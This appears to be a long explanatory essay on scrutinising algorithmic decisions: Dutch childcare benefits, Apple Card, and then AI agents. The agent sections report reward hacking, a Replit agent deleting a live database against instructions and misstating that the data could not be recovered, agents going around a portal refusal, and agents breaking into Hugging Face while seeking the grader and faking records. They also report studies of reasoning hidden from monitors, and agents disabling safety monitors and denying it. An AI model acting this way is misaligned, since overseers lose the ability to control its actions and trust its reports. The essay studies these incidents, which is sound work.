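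In DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), public administration professor Bert Marseille said it was out of all proportion to demand 10,000 euros from someone who couldn't justify a claim for 10. He added that the law did not require the authority to do this, and that the highest administrative court had failed by allowing it. These rules would have ruined families even if the model had selected them at random.

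The goal was also wrong in a way that no risk score could reveal. The tax authority had to show that its anti-fraud methods recovered enough money to cover their costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were true. The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, but a parent can make a mistake without committing fraud.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) also describes a discriminatory loop. It could have worked like the one in predictive policing, with checks on applicants in place of patrols. Amnesty doesn't measure the size of the effect.

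### What the Dutch inquiries found

According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the privacy regulator reported in July 2020 that the tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator called this processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". It later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros, and the finance ministry another 3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the affected parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

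The regulator's investigation followed complaints from a childminder agency in Eindhoven and a daycare centre in Almere, NL Times reports, rather than an explanation of a score. Half of the parents at the daycare centre had lost their allowances, and almost all of them were of foreign origin. A single parent couldn't have seen this pattern from her own letter, however detailed it was.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later measured the pattern for the whole country, and Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, published the Institute's account of the method. The Institute obtained data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018, and compared people of foreign and Dutch descent using odds ratios. The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected, and the odds ratio here is the odds for people of foreign descent divided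 by the odds for people of Dutch descent. For the risk model, the ratio was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018. If the model selected 10 of every 1,000 people of Dutch descent, a ratio of 8.39 would mean it selected about 78 of every 1,000 people of foreign descent.

These figures don't show how much of the difference came from the citizenship factor and how much from income or anything else. The Institute treated them as grounds for presuming indirect discrimination, which the tax authority would then have to disprove in individual cases. The ratio also fell between the two years. A strong feedback loop would not produce that fall on its own, though other changes may have hidden one. But the Institute could measure the disparity without inspecting the model. It needed data on the outcomes and each person's descent, and the first set took about five months to arrive.

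### The Apple Card complaints

In 2019, Apple Card customers complained that women were getting lower credit limits than men with similar finances. Cickovic and Serafino note that sex was not an explicit input to the model, and say that attribution methods struggle to explain such an outcome. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

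When sex is an input, a single explanation can reveal its influence. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, Sokol and Flach (2019) trained a decision tree on German credit records, and two of its counterfactuals show, without any statistics, that something is wrong with its rules. In one, the decision would have changed had the applicant been a man. In the other, a refused applicant would have got the loan with more than £100 in savings, but also with no savings account or by leaving her savings undisclosed.

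The Apple Card case is different, because changing a customer's sex can't change the output of a model that doesn't take sex as an input. This would be true even if the model used a nearly perfect substitute for sex, so a customer would learn very little from a letter saying that changing their sex would not have changed the result.

Suppose a card company sets limits at $1,000 for each year of credit history in the customer's own name. A woman with 4 years gets $4,000 and her husband with 12 years gets $12,000, although they share their income and home. A letter citing her short credit history as the reason would be accurate. She could check the 4 years for mistakes, and she would know why her limit was lower than his. She still couldn't tell whether women generally have shorter histories in their own names, or whether the length of a history predicts repayment equally well for both sexes.

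Clear reasons might have answered many of the Apple Card complaints and prevented some of the suspicion. But customers could not have used them to establish whether the lender was discriminating, because that depends on how it treats customers as a group. The regulator's finding is also limited, because a lender can comply with discrimination law and still set credit limits by a measure that doesn't serve its customers well.

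### Which scrutiny found which fault

The table sorts the main cases by fault. "Could have" marks scrutiny that might have caught a fault earlier or more clearly.

| Case | Fault | Scrutiny that found it, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup classifier | Wrong input: stray words such as "Posting" | LIME explanations and a test on fresh web pages |
| Horse photographs | Wrong input: source tags | Heat maps, confirmed by cutting and pasting the tags |
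| COVID-19 X-rays | Wrong input: markers and patient positioning | A test on outside data, then heat maps and marker swaps |
| Pneumonia model | Wrong target: deaths after treatment | Doctors reading the rules |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Wrong target: billing records | An outside test with a different definition of sepsis |
| Health-cost algorithm | Wrong target: cost instead of illness | A comparison of scores with illness, by race |
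| England's exam grades | Wrong target: a school's past results | Students on results day; open debate beforehand could have |
| GPT-4o update | Wrong target: approval in the moment | Users; the expert testers' doubts could have |
| Facebook's feed | Wrong target, and publishers adapted to it | Staff research on publishers and political parties |
| Predictive policing | Changed surroundings: patrols shape the crime records | Simulations and a comparison with health surveys |
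| Science careers advertisement | Surroundings: probably rival bids for women's attention | A count of who saw the advertisement |
| Zillow Offers | Forecast errors, and probably sellers' choice of which offers to accept | Losses; comparing errors on accepted and refused offers could have |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Wrong input, wrong goal, harsh rules and possibly a feedback loop | Complaints, official inquiries and outcome statistics; a list of points could have exposed the citizenship factor |
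| Apple Card | Suspected discrimination; the regulator found none that was unlawful | The regulator's investigation; reasons to single customers could not have settled it |

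## Can the behaviour of AI agents be explained?

Most of the systems described so far produce one output per case, so an applicant can ask why she scored 25. An AI agent may take thousands of actions on one task, and each action depends on the results of earlier ones. A feature attribution could explain at most one word of the text an agent writes. But agents, unlike loan models, also write out their reasoning in a chain of thought. Investigators of recent incidents have relied heavily on these texts. How well these texts explain an agent's actions depends partly on what its training rewarded.

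### Rewarding a passed check

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If π_θ is the model with parameters θ, τ is one attempt and R(τ) is its score, training tries to raise the average score

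J(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} [ R(τ) ].

A standard way to do this is to change θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} [ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ is everything the agent has seen up to that point. The score multiplies the whole sum, so a successful attempt strengthens all of its actions, including any that cheated. What the developers wanted enters the formula only through R.

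Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that identifies leap years, and the grader tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. The agent could write a function that returns true for 2000 and 2024 and false for every other year. This passes all three tests and earns full reward, but it is wrong for 2028. The developer wanted a correct function but rewarded passing the tests. This is reward hacking, like the pinball network's trick with the scoring switch, and a case of Goodhart's law.

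Training can make such shortcuts common even if they start out rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 2 per cent of its attempts and cheating always works, while honest attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time. Then 11.8 per cent of attempts pass, and about one in six of those passes comes from cheating. If the task has no honest solution, every pass comes from cheating, so training can reinforce only cheating.

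Developers create impossible tasks by accident. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. The agent kept trying for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to break through to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent had to recreate a software package. It found a flaw in its test environment, copied the original package and received a high reward. Its chain of thought included the question of whether this was allowed, followed by "We just need solve. Fine."

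OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that also assess how an agent did a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken. This should help with the leap-year function, since a grader that checks the code will detect the trick. But such a grader relies on a record of the attempt, which becomes a new proxy, and an agent may learn to make the record look good.

### Replit and the Medicare portal

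In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. In replies that Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results. It also wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin then did so.

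A person might say they "panicked" after such a mistake, and a model trained on human writing can produce the word whatever caused the deletion. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered, which anyone could check, so there is little reason to trust its uncheckable explanation for the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to keep development databases separate from live ones, which it could do without knowing the agent's reasons. Nothing published shows that the deletion was reward hacking, and it may have been a plain error.

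The Australian case looks more like a search for answers. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about health data and government spending. When the portal refused the agent's request, the agent found a way around the refusal. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, not patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

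In that statement, OpenAI described the agent's task and said that the result was unwanted, but didn't explain why this agent went around a refusal instead of reporting that the data were unavailable. Reward for correct answers is a plausible cause, because an agent that gives up on a question gets no reward, but the statement contains no evidence for it. Australia's investigation was still under way in late September.

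### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

Investigators know much more about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to work alone and offline, using one particular flaw in a target program to obtain a secret string called a flag. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

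Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An outside investigation in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gave a somewhat different account of the motive. It examined about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

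The investigators found that within hours the agents had worked out a shortcut for producing their flags. But the agents had also read the paper that introduced the test, and concluded from it that the grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. For many tasks, using that flaw was impossible. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any agent could have passed by submitting its flag. Instead, agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and the break-in grew out of a search for clues about how the grader worked. Some also developed ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. Expecting a grader to judge how they worked led these agents to forge evidence, so a grader that actually does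 this could have the same effect.

The investigators used a language model to tag the motives expressed in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could express more than one motive.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
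| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The language model classed the grader as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap, since most agents mentioned both motives, and Wijk and colleagues think many of the agents classed as looking for solutions may have wanted the records for other reasons. OpenAI's account also covers a longer period. The later account of motive is better supported than the one from July, but "cheating to find answers" and "cheating to learn how to cheat" differ less than they first seem to.

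The tags are weak evidence of what caused the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, had taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check its tags in detail. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. All 100 agents in the sample joined the attack, so the tags cannot show that interest in the grader made agents join. That would require a comparison with agents that stayed out, but over 90 per cent of the agents active on the main message board at the time took part.

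Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on interpreting what agents wrote about their motives. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, which strongly suggests that being stuck mattered. In an experiment, OpenAI also found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

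The search for the grader fits the explanation that each agent did whatever raised its own score, but much of the cooperation does not. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding on others' work. OpenAI suspects that training agents to work in teams carried over to agents that were meant to work alone. It also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced it. This finding fits Acemoglu's suspicion that narrow metrics lie behind such incidents, but OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed", and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training.

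### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

All of this assumes that an agent's chain of thought is related to what it does. Researchers can test this by changing the input, checking whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the written reasoning mentions the change to the input. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now very old models. In one version, they first showed the model worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). In another, they added a remark that the user thought a certain answer was correct.

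The models moved towards the suggested answers, and accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias. A reader unaware of the manipulation would have thought the models had made ordinary mistakes.

Those models hadn't been trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option and a message that said the answer had been obtained through unauthorised access. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and R1 in 39 per cent.

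They also trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Anyone relying on the reasoning to detect reward hacking would have missed nearly all of it.

Despite these results, a chain of thought may still be informative when a task requires written reasoning. Copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning, so the model has nothing to write down. But an agent that plans a break-in over several days has to keep track of what it has tried, and must write much of that down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models had much more trouble hiding a task from a monitor when the task was hard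 enough to require written reasoning.

The transcripts of the Hugging Face agents support this argument. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and one noted that the attack was outside its task before adding, "peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate after seeing this incident, so the monitoring might do less well on the next one. But the transcripts clearly contained information that would have helped.

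The agents may have written so openly because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who train models not to write such things could therefore lose evidence of misbehaviour without stopping it.

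### What newer models can leave unwritten

The argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks gets weaker as they learn to do more without writing. A monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Transformer reports that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. This was about ten times better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

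Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought (CoT). In one test, researchers told models to answer a question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra managed it. It could also leave incriminating information out of its CoT, and appeared more likely to do so when there were signs of monitoring. OpenAI concedes that this control "reduces the trustworthiness of CoT for detecting model alignment". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, or how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what a model is doing.

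These findings make it harder to interpret a result in OpenAI's safety overview. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but the monitor may also have missed more of its misbehaviour. For example, if both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and a monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's because Astra's reasoning revealed less, the flags would fall by half with no improvement in behaviour. If the flags depended on reading the reasoning, OpenAI would need to know how many cases its monitor misses for each model to tell these possibilities apart. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can show, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

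### Looking inside the model

Researchers can avoid relying on what a model writes by examining the calculation itself. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, one list for each layer of the network. A single number usually has no clear meaning, but certain combinations of numbers tend to occur with particular concepts, such as Texas. In this field, people call such a combination a feature, though it isn't an input like income or debt. A common way to find these internal features is to approximate the list of numbers h as

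h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the combination for feature i and aᵢ is its strength. A program called a sparse autoencoder learns the combinations by minimising the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the strengths, so that most of them are zero for any given text. A person then looks at the texts that activate a feature strongly and gives it a name. The name is an interpretation, and it can be wrong.

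An attribution graph shows which of these features a prompt activates, how much each contributes to later ones, and how they lead to the next word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas features and then to Austin. They checked this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. This check makes the method convincing because it shows that the Texas features affect the answer.

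They also found a clear case of a model giving a false account of how it reached an answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path in the graph estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that description from texts by people. Like the Replit agent's statement that it "panicked", the description was not a report of what the model had computed.

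The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding a graph took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face incident are millions of words or word fragments long. The graphs also describe a simplified copy of the model, so, as with LIME, the explanation may not be faithful to the original. For now, someone investigating an agent could at best use the graphs on a few decisive moments already identified from other evidence.

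### A search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could discover a language model's goal when the model wouldn't reveal it. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in the programs that score AI answers. According to one document, for example, these programs prefer recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores and not just 47 separate habits.

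Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective, one of them in about 90 minutes. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and well-chosen questions. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

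This is better evidence than most about explaining a model's behaviour because the researchers knew the answer, as with the planted shortcuts used to test heat maps. It suggests that outside investigators need more than chat access. But the successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the analysis of internals contributed. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the training documents described the biases in plain language that they could search for. A goal that emerged gradually from rewards, as may have happened before the Hugging Face incident, would leave no such documents.

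### Two agents that switched off monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, while doing ordinary programming work, had weakened the systems that detect misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases. In the first, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback on the messaging service Slack, and told it not to post there. The agent first decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent, working under the first, agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed course and ordered the second to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording problems, but no human received its alerts.

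In the second case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it handed the job to a helper, it weakened the instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both then treated that phrase as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked directly, the agent denied having removed it.

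OpenAI could see in the text of each decision where an instruction changed and which action followed, but it still said, "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." The text shows that the Sol agent considered two readings of its instructions and chose the one that silenced the alerts, but not why it chose that one. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI is considering two explanations, that the agents were overzealous in following instructions or that they tend to evade monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* adds that the company is testing whether its models look for reasons to justify avoiding oversight. If they do, the reasons they write down would be as misleading as those in Turpin's experiment.

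Besides these incidents, OpenAI had seen several similar cases in which an agent started other programs or agents with monitoring switched off. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no outside parties affected by the two cases. According to the Czech news site Refresher, the company now plans to publish such cases faster, even before it knows their cause. This is sensible, since outsiders may think of explanations that the company hasn't tested.

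### What an explanation would have to predict

Both of OpenAI's possible explanations fit what happened, so we can't decide between them by retelling the incidents in more detail. But the two explanations make different predictions about cases that haven't happened yet, and an adequate explanation would have to predict those cases correctly.

| Change to the task | If the agent is overzealous with instructions | If the agent tends to evade monitoring |
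|---|---|---|
| Replace the monitor with a routine check of code style | It removes the check about as often | It removes the check less often |
| State that the instruction doesn't cover the monitor | It leaves the monitor alone | It finds another reason to remove it |
| Remove the instruction that seemed to give permission | It leaves the monitor alone | It sometimes removes the monitor anyway |

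OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, which could compare cases of this kind. Suppose it runs each case in the first pair 1,000 times. If the agent removes the monitor 40 times and the style check 38 times, there is no sign that it is especially prone to avoiding oversight. If it removes the monitor 40 times but the style check only 5 times, that is a sign that it is.

A language model's output is partly random, so OpenAI also plans to restart agents repeatedly from the same point and record how they continue. If the Sol agent silenced the alerts in 600 of 1,000 restarts, the instructions up to that point would nearly account for the behaviour. If it did so in only 3, the explanation would also have to cover why the agent, with the same instructions, left the alerts on in the other 997.

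The third plan is to probe the model's internal activity, for example by training a simple program to recognise when the model is about to avoid monitoring. A successful probe would show that the information is present in the model. To show that it affects what the agent does, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

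Rare behaviour is the hardest to predict. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, developers need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An explanation that identified the conditions behind the behaviour would let them test those conditions directly. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced its behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause. A good explanation should make it possible to answer all of these questions before another incident occurs.

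By this standard, the account of the Hugging Face break-in is still incomplete, although it is the most detailed one published about such an incident. If the agents attacked because they expected a second check, agents that know that only the flag counts should submit it and stop. If training reinforced the cheating, a model trained the same way but without reward for cheating should break in less often. Researchers can run the first test on other models. But OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.
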